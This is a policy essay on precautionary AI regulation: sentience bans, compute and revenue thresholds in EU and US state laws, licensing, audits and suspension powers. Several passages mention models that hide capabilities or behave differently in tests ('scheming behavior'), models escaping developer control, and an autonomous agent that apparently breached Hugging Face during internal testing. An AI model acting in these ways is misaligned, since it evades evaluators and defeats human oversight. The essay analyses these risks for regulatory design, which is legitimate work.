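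A government might ban a preservative while toxicologists carry out a seven-year study. If the ban expires after five years, the preservative returns to the shops before anyone knows the result, and its producer has a reason to slow the study down. If the law instead requires only a review every two years, officials can find the data inconclusive each time and keep the ban indefinitely.

The government could promise to lift its ban on the preservative if two independent laboratories find no liver damage in rats at 100 times the normal dose. Everyone would know what to study, and officials could not easily raise the standard afterwards. However, the laboratories might find that the preservative damages the kidneys instead, and the government would then have promised to lift a ban that it had good reason to keep.

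It seems best to combine the three. The law could state the condition, let officials depart from it if they publish evidence of a different harm, and set a date for a final decision soon after the study is due to end. Whether the ban should lapse if nobody decides by then depends on how serious a mistake would be. Automatic expiry is reasonable if doctors can treat the harm. If the harm is irreversible, it is safer to keep the ban and let the producer go to court to demand a decision. Anyone setting conditions for ending a pause in AI development faces the same choice.

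### Bans that stop the research

A condition for lifting a ban is useless if the ban prevents anyone from meeting it. The European Commission notes that the approval rules for suspect products include an exception allowing their use in tests, even when nobody can yet evaluate the risk. Researchers can limit the danger of such tests by running them in stages.

Suppose a banned product harms 5 per cent of its users. A trial on 3,000 people would harm about 150 of them. Researchers could instead begin with 30 people, then move to 300 and finally to 3,000, continuing only if nobody in the previous group fell ill. The group of 30 would have a 79 per cent chance of revealing the harm, and the group of 300 would almost certainly reveal it. On average, fewer than five people would fall ill in the staged trial.

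Staged trials work best when harm appears quickly and affects only the people taking part. They would provide little evidence about cancers that take decades to develop, and a plant disease could escape from a trial orchard. In such cases, the evidence may have to come from countries without the ban. Americans who eat hormone-treated beef provide some, but they differ from Europeans in too many other ways for a simple comparison.

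A worldwide ban would remove that source too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed one, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that people may create vast numbers of artificial beings that suffer, and he also proposes a duty to fund research on that risk. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, points out that a ban could also prevent scientists from gaining knowledge. Artificial copies of animal nervous systems could teach them about real ones, and might eventually replace some animal experiments.

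Some of the research Metzinger wants could continue under his ban, including studies of consciousness in people and animals and of existing AI systems. But it would be hard to learn how an artificial nervous system behaves without building one. For brain tissue grown in laboratories, Birch suggests narrower bans, temporary or indefinite, on the kinds that might be able to feel. Research on other kinds could continue.

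### Rules that run ahead of the evidence

Birch also thinks that AI regulators should not wait for evidence that current systems can suffer. Under his run-ahead principle, measures on sentient AI should go beyond what would be proportionate to the risks of current technology and consider "credible future trajectories". He fears that a breakthrough could come before society has discussed how to respond, as the atomic bomb did for everyone outside the Manhattan Project. Harmful practices are also hard to reverse once they have spread. He gives the example of very fast-growing chickens, and asks whether someone who could return to the 1950s would stop farmers from breeding them.

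The time it takes to make rules is another argument for the principle. Suppose the number of AI systems that might be able to suffer doubles every year and a law takes three years to pass. By the time a law designed for today's number came into force, there would be eight times as many systems. If officials could update the rules in six months, as powers to change the thresholds in AI laws might allow, the number would grow by only about 40 per cent, so officials would have less growth to anticipate.

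The principle seems to conflict with the demand that measures follow present evidence. Birch defines a "sentience candidate" as a system with a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. In 2024 he believed that no AI system yet qualified, so a rule based only on current systems might require nothing. Trade law also requires a state to have some information that indicates a risk, and a rational link between that information and the measure.

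However, a forecast can rest on evidence that already exists. A port that builds a sea wall for 2060 relies on measurements engineers have already taken. A forecast about AI can justify a measure in the same way if there are good reasons to believe it, and those reasons are better for some kinds of AI than for others. If researchers copied the nervous system of a possibly sentient animal neuron by neuron, the copy might be sentient too, so there is an identifiable path from present work to possible harm. The path is harder to trace for large language models. Birch warns that these models can imitate human talk about feelings because they learned from human text, and that researchers cannot yet tell from the models' inner workings whether the models feel anything.

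Run-ahead rules are also hard to review. If sentient AI always seems to be ten years away, a rule that looks ten years ahead never has to end, because officials can replace each failed forecast with a new one. They could prevent this by recording a dated forecast, such as a working copy of a mouse brain by 2035, and relaxing the rule if the forecast proves wrong. This would fit Birch's general requirement that society revisit its precautions periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges.

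How far a rule may go beyond the current evidence should also depend on how burdensome it is. Birch considers Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 worth debating, but he leans towards letting the research continue under licences and an enforceable code of practice, because he thinks its potential benefits are significant. His suggestions for the code include a duty to publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, that duty would have burdened companies far less than the ban, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

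## Obligations that fall only on frontier AI developers

Even a light duty can be unfair if only a few companies bear it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risk of a catastrophe and to publish or report the results. Other developers have much lighter duties. If the two groups are comparable, the principle of non-discrimination requires an objective reason for treating them differently.

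Large and small developers can create comparable hazards. The three state laws all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The definition does not depend on the developer's size, so lawmakers need some other reason to treat large and small developers differently.

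### Whom the four laws cover

The EU's AI Act singles out models regardless of the size of the company behind them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks, but lets the provider argue that, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

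California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York adopted both thresholds in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois also adopted them in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026.

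| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Adding or removing a single model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) | No test | Provider can rebut, Commission can designate | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for heavier duties | No procedure | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for heavier duties | No procedure | In effect 1 January 2027 |
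| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for heavier duties | No procedure | In effect 1 January 2027, safety framework from 2028 |

In all three states, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. Exempting smaller developers from these penalties is hard to justify as a way to reduce their burden, because reporting an incident takes little effort and an accident at a small company can be just as deadly.

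New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Research without outside users may expose fewer people to harm, which would be an objective ground for the exemption. But a New Jersey university that runs its model in New York gets no exemption even if its research has no outside users either, so the distinction depends on location rather than risk. The unfairness is mostly theoretical for now, because few universities can afford that much compute.

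### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. By these estimates, GPT-4 is at twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, while Grok 4 is at 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one.

Epoch also judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and was generally more capable. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have scrutinized the less capable one more closely.

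Lawmakers use compute anyway because developers can measure it early. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's recitals, providers should know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. California has told its Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders often have to rely on estimates like Epoch's.

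A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Whether this growth is a fault depends on the law's purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the systemic-risk class as the most advanced models of their time, or models with an equivalent impact. The Commission expects the models in this class to change as the technology advances and society adapts. If the aim is to cover only the leading models, a fixed threshold soon covers too many and should rise.

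If the aim is to cover every model with a dangerous ability, the threshold may have to fall, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose training a model to design a dangerous virus takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and half as many each year after that. By 2028, training a model with the same ability would take only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold in all three states.

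California's legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also found that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation might then be needed. Starting with the frontier is defensible, but the state will need a way to notice when models behind it have become dangerous too, and a yearly review that only keeps the definition at the frontier will not provide that.

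### Grounds for treating developers differently

New abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, before anyone has had time to study them, and the developers of those models are the first who can gather the missing evidence. These are good objective grounds for requiring frontier developers to investigate their models. The grounds weaken as a model ages and researchers learn what it can do.

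Larger companies can also pay for the work more easily. If a safety framework and its risk assessments cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. A government might reasonably exempt the smaller company.

Few small companies come near the states' compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue has therefore spent seven times its revenue on one training run, presumably with investors' money, and another $5 million would add less than 4 per cent to the bill. The revenue threshold therefore mainly helps companies that have a lot of capital but low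 sales.

The EU's threshold is easier to reach. On the same assumptions, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a modest-sized company could afford, and Article 51 has no revenue test to exempt it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU has extended simpler documentation and reduced fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover, or €129 million on the balance sheet. These changes did not alter the systemic-risk class.

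Revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its models. Five invented developers show how the tests work:

| Developer | Training compute | Yearly revenue | EU systemic-risk class | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Presumed | Full duties |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Presumed | Lighter duties |
| Supermarket group | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | Presumed | Full duties |
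| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Presumed | None |
| Developer of a small but capable model | 4 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | Only if its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it | None |

The start-up used more compute than the supermarket group and may have the more dangerous model, but its duties are lighter until the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million. Revenue partly indicates exposure, because a company that earns a lot from AI probably has many users. But the supermarket's revenue comes from groceries, and someone could steal the start-up's model before the company had sold anything.

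Counting affiliates' revenue makes more sense, because otherwise a rich company could avoid the heavier duties by putting its models into a subsidiary with few sales.

### How lawmakers settled on the figures

The $500 million threshold was partly a political compromise. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the sponsors of SB 53 raised it from $100 million in response to opposition. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so the legislature must pass another bill to change the thresholds.

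New York originally used costs instead of revenue. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. This test would have covered the well-funded start-up. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to align the bill with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced the compute-based definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

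Illinois then used the same thresholds. The state laws are consistent with one another, which makes compliance easier and comes close to meeting the European Commission's requirement of consistency with comparable measures. But the Commission assumes the earlier measure rests on complete data, and California's did not. New York and Illinois may have copied a concession to opponents in California as well as a judgment about risk.

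Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. This could lead to discrimination, because a threshold set just above the compute of European models would look neutral but apply mainly to American ones. The countries' motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, though, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

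An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of July 2026. If the review never led to a decision, the law would cover many more companies than the "handful" the Commission described in 2024.

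### Who may escape and who may gain

Developers can make capable models for much less than the largest training runs cost. Pinsent Masons cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models performed well with comparatively little training compute. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The state laws count the operations used to train and later modify a model, but their definitions do not mention the operations used to train the larger model it imitates.

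New York's first version partly closed this gap. It also covered models with capabilities similar to a larger frontier model's if their compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 per cent of the present threshold. The final version covers such a model only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself.

On paper, the laws also cover foreign developers. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring concludes that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there. In practice, New York may find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. If that company has published its model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, people can run the model without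 the company's help. American developers would then bear duties that some of their competitors could ignore. This is less serious while the laws are aimed at the newest abilities, because open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones.

A law that burdens only the largest companies may help their rivals, but it could also protect the companies it covers. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. If full compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 1% for one that has just passed $500 million. Established companies can also afford lobbyists to shape later versions of the rules.

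The objection that these duties make it harder for new companies to compete is fairly weak against the present state laws, because the heavier duties start only at $500 million in revenue, when a company can afford a compliance department. The objection would be stronger if the laws applied the same duties to every frontier developer or made the duties much more expensive. Dropping the revenue test would weaken the objection that the laws treat equally dangerous models differently, but it would strengthen the objection about competition.

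### Other triggers and their errors

A capability-based trigger applies to a model because of what it can do. The AI Act starts from this idea, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models by capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung favoured the same basis for companies' own decisions.

Capability-based triggers target dangerous abilities directly and can cover small models that compute thresholds miss. But they cover too few models if testers fail to discover a dangerous ability, and too many if the tests measure harmless skills such as passing school exams. Developers may also not find out until after training that the law covers them, which is too late for duties that should apply during training.

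*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, should trigger regulation. This approach avoids arguments about individual models and suits risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything. However, it could cover a carmaker that spends heavily on software that only recognises road signs, and miss a company that builds a dangerous model on a small budget.

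Whether a law requires developers or models to meet two tests or just one affects which error is more likely. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both the compute and the revenue test. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered a model that either used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. Accepting either test makes a law less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to include a harmless one that was merely expensive.

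The EU's arrangement seems the best of the four because it can correct both errors. The compute threshold gives developers early notice, the Commission can add a dangerous model below it, and a provider can argue that a model above it is harmless. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that such an argument must rest on the model's capabilities. This burden is fair if the Commission accepts reliable test results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones, rather than demanding proof that it is harmless.

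How many developers a law should cover also depends on what it requires of them. Suppose a state considers adding 20 smaller developers. Full duties at $5 million each would cost $100 million a year. That cost would break even if the duties lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 10 percentage points, or of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 points. If a duty to report incidents cost each developer only $100,000 a year, the break-even reductions would be 0.2 and 0.002 points. A state could therefore justify extending incident reporting to many more developers than the full duties, including some below the present compute threshold.

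## Licensing of AI models

A developer that needs a licence cannot legally release a model until an authority approves it, whereas one that only has to report incidents can release a model whenever it likes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the licence requirement "approval regulation" and extends it to developing a product as well as marketing it.

Licensing differs most from other rules when nobody knows whether a model is safe:

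| Rule | What the developer must do | What happens if nobody knows whether the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give an authority its name and details | It may release the model |
| Disclosure | Publish its test results or safety plans | It may release the model, but readers may notice the gap |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its work | It may release the model unless officials have a separate power to stop it |
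| Liability | Pay for harm that the model causes | It may release the model, and pays only if victims prove their case |
| Licensing | Satisfy an authority beforehand | It may not release the model |

Missing evidence counts against the developer under a licensing rule, whereas the other rules usually require an official who wants to stop the model, or a victim who wants compensation, to find the evidence. As with medicines and pesticides, the authority should ask for evidence that a competent laboratory can produce, not for proof that the model is harmless.

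Some rules that resemble licensing require only registration. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement. The statement would cover only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official would judge the model.

### Who would apply, and who would decide

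*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licences both for deploying a model widely and for developing one. It suggested that deployment licences might not be enough, because someone might steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups, so a model may have large effects before its official launch.

Licensing had prominent supporters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval scheme, quotes Senate testimony from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in favour of risk assessments and "licensing requirements". Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". A framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have required applicants to have programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, which are mostly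 conditions on the company rather than the model.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* goes further and would require a safety case before development begins, drawing on the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Regulators would then follow the model through each stage.

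Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is milder than their framework. It would work in four steps:

1. A developer whose system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train joins a testing programme at the Department of Energy.
2. On request, it hands over the system's code, training data and weights.
3. Government testers attack the system as a skilled hostile user would, and report the risks to the developer.
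4. The developer may deploy the system as long as it has complied. Otherwise it pays at least $1 million a day.

The bill would make testing compulsory but would not require a licence. It sets no pass mark, so a developer could deploy a system even after a terrible report. The department would, however, have to recommend licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days.

Two proposals from 2026 would require government permission. Representative Pramila Jayapal published the outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), she says that to be an AI company "you have to obtain a public charter". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose stopping advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules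 and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a permit system.

| Proposal | Who applies | For what | On what evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal | AI companies | A charter to operate, renewed every 10 years | Compliance with the charter's conditions | Congress if the company is worth $1 billion or more, otherwise a new authority |
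| Jayapal | Companies with high-risk systems | Release of the system | Tests in isolated government facilities | The federal government |
| Sanders and Casar | Developers of "advanced" AI | Permission to develop it | Model review, with full access to the company's infrastructure | A new federal department |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators, not developers | A licence to assess very large developers | Proof of independence and adequate methods | An official in the Department of Commerce |

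None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had shelved a draft order on reviewing models before release because he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead.

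### Telling a safe model from an unsafe one

Most precautions, such as the limits on the fuel additive, easily pass the suitability test. Licensing is less certain to pass because it reduces harm only if the authority can tell which models to refuse.

Suppose developers apply for licences for 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A good test fails eight of the dangerous models and nine of the 90 safe ones. The authority licenses the other 83, of which two, or 2.4 per cent, are dangerous. But if the test fails dangerous and safe models at the same rate of one in ten, the authority licenses 90 models, of which nine, or 10 per cent, are dangerous. That is the same proportion as before the test, and the public may trust those nine models because they have a licence.

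A test can lose its value when it becomes too easy. If every new model scores 98 per cent on a biology exam, evaluators cannot use the exam to tell which models could help someone make a weapon. A licensing law that named particular exams would soon require useless ones. The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring evaluators to explain how their methods will keep pace with technology, and they would lose their licences if the methods became obsolete.

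A harder problem arises if a model behaves well in tests but not in real use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a system's hiding of its true capabilities or objectives as "scheming behavior". More tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem if the model can distinguish all of them from real use. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them."

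Evaluators can still learn a good deal. If experts with full access to a weak model try for weeks to get help with a weapon and fail, their failure is fair evidence that the model cannot give much help. A capable model that refuses to help is harder to judge, because someone may find a way round the refusal. A test that a model fails is also more informative than one it passes, since the failure shows a danger directly. Officials can also check, without relying on the model's behaviour, whether a company guards its weights, monitors its systems and reports accidents.

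On this evidence, a licence seems suitable for enforcing security and for stopping models that have failed a test, but it is much less suitable for certifying that a powerful model is safe.

The timing of a licence also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so a licence required only for release would have come too late. A development licence could have applied, but officials would have had to grant it before anyone could test the finished model. A reasonable compromise is to approve models in stages, with security conditions set before training and the model tested before each wider use.

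### What drug and aircraft regulators can measure

A drug company usually tests a medicine on animals, then on a few people, and then on hundreds or thousands of patients. In the largest trials, the company compares patients who take the medicine with similar patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The dose is known, the participants resemble future patients, and the drug sold is chemically the same as the drug tested.

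Aircraft engineers can test a wing at one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. They can also calculate risks too small to observe. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This is roughly the maximum rate regulators allow for failures that could destroy an airliner.

AI evaluators have no comparable way to reach such small numbers. As with hormone residues in beef, 3 million test conversations without a dangerous answer would show only that the true rate is probably below about one in a million. If the public has 500 million conversations a day with the model, that rate still allows up to 500 dangerous answers daily. This estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, but attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers missed.

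Evaluators can't simply multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate how often both will fail, because the same trick may defeat both. A model also changes after approval, as users connect it to new tools and anyone who has its weights can train it further.

Medicine and aviation regulators make mistakes despite these advantages. American officials approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. They also certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases companies and regulators could take the product out of use and learn from what happened, which might not be possible after a catastrophe caused by AI.

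Supporters of licensing can reply that approval came before good measurement in other fields. From 1938, the United States required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1962. A licensing authority could likewise help create the science it needs, because developers would have a strong reason to pay for better tests. Licensing therefore need not wait for perfect tests, though this does not justify treating an early AI licence as equal to a drug approval.

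### Audits, disclosure and promises

Licensing is necessary only if no milder measure would reach the chosen level of protection. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, gives a good reason for not relying on liability alone. Insurance and compensation funds depend on companies being able to pay for harm "after the fact", which they could not do for an existential catastrophe.

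Disclosure places little burden on developers and helps outsiders criticise a safety plan, but a developer can publish a poor plan and carry on. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A developer that releases a model every three months would release about four between audits, so a yearly audit cannot replace a check before each release. But an auditor who examines how a company uses its own models may find dangers that a release licence would not cover.

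The Foundation for American Innovation explains that under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would certify that large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and licensed evaluators would judge whether the practices of very large developers are adequate. A company whose framework ignored biological weapons could pass the compliance audit but should fail the adequacy assessment.

California signed two milder laws in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law does not require anyone to hire one in order to develop or deploy AI. The scheme is "voluntary", according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. AB 1405 adds a state registry of AI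 auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Neither law would stop a careless developer, so they do not protect people as well as a licence would. They may still help prepare for compulsory audits or licensing, both of which need competent evaluators. A developer also has some reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm.

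The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, and AP reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. The Common Dreams article calls such self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". That judgment is too harsh if the auditors find and correct real faults, but a company can abandon a promise when a rival moves ahead, which is when the public most needs it kept. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders similarly complains that companies have not taken "meaningful steps" to back up earlier pledges to halt unsafe development.

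The European Union's AI Act offers an alternative to licensing, in which providers of general-purpose models do not need approval before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find problems itself, but it can act before a disaster happens.

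Withdrawing a model works well when it runs only on its developer's computers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, because copies will remain on other people's machines. The argument that a licence is necessary is therefore much stronger for publishing a dangerous model's weights than for offering the same model online.

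The FRONTIER Act would combine regular assessment with a power to suspend. For a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it would work like this:

1. A licensed evaluator reports to the government and the developer at least every six months, and covers internal use as well as released models.
2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
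3. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

This might protect people almost as well as a licence against dangers that an evaluator can identify. It protects them less against dangers that nobody understands yet, because the Secretary has to find that a catastrophic risk is "imminent" and give reasons. If the risk is uncertain, the model stays in use, whereas a licensing requirement would keep it out of use.

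Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in October 2026, would set a higher bar for halting a model. CNA reports that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to order the halt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

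A small change to either bill would narrow the gap by also letting officials suspend a model when its developer has withheld evidence or refused a test, without having to show that disaster is close. Together with compulsory testing before release, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this power would put much of the burden of producing evidence on the developer. It would then be hard to argue that a general licence is necessary for models that their developers can withdraw.

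### Delay, cost and mistakes in both directions

A few weeks can matter a lot to developers. PPC Land reports that a draft of Trump's executive order proposed giving the government 90 days to examine models, and that the order he signed in June 2026 allows 30 days, after industry objections. The arrangement is voluntary, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

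Suppose each month of delay costs the developer and its customers $500 million in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A 30-day review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points. A 90-day review has to lower it by 0.15 points, so the extra 60 days are justified only if they let testers remove another 0.1 points of risk. Officials could roughly judge this by asking which tests take longer than a month and what those tests have found before.

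The authority also needs enough staff. If it examines five models at a time for 30 days each, it can handle about 60 a year. If more than 200 models are trained with over 10²⁶ operations by 2030, as analysts have projected, and each needs a licence, most applicants would face a long queue. The authority could avoid this by requiring licences only for models with new and potentially dangerous abilities, and by letting developers of older kinds of model rely on earlier results.

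A licensing queue does the most damage to new companies, which must pay staff and investors before they have anything to sell. Jayapal's framework would add a political obstacle by requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress. But it would also limit the power of large companies by barring them from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

Licensing a dangerous AI model and refusing a safe one can both do harm, but the harm from refusal is harder to see. If officials license a model that later kills people, everyone will know whom to blame, whereas if they refuse a safe model that would have sped up medical research, the patients it would have helped will probably never find out. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often, although a government that wants to win a technological race may push them to approve too often.

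Private evaluators face mixed incentives too. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That encourages evaluators to give warnings, but the developer would choose its evaluator and might avoid one that warned too much.

The bill also sets in advance how to weigh benefits against risks. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, and the European Commission would have called that choice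 political. Under the bill, a private evaluator would make that decision for them, using a probability that nobody can estimate well.

These drawbacks are a reason not to require a general licence for a model that its developer can switch off, because compulsory tests and a power to suspend would avoid most of the delay. They are a weaker reason not to require a licence for publishing the weights of a model that has shown a dangerous ability. Waiting a few months may be expensive, but the developer can still publish afterwards, and nobody can undo a mistaken publication.

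## Limits on what AI models may do and who may use them

A developer can also release a powerful model but keep its most dangerous abilities from most users. A capability restriction of this kind is one of the milder alternatives to a ban that the European Commission wants officials to consider. Developers use four main forms:

| Form | How it works | What the ordinary user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines dangerous requests, or a separate program (a classifier) blocks them or passes them to a weaker model | Answers to some requests |
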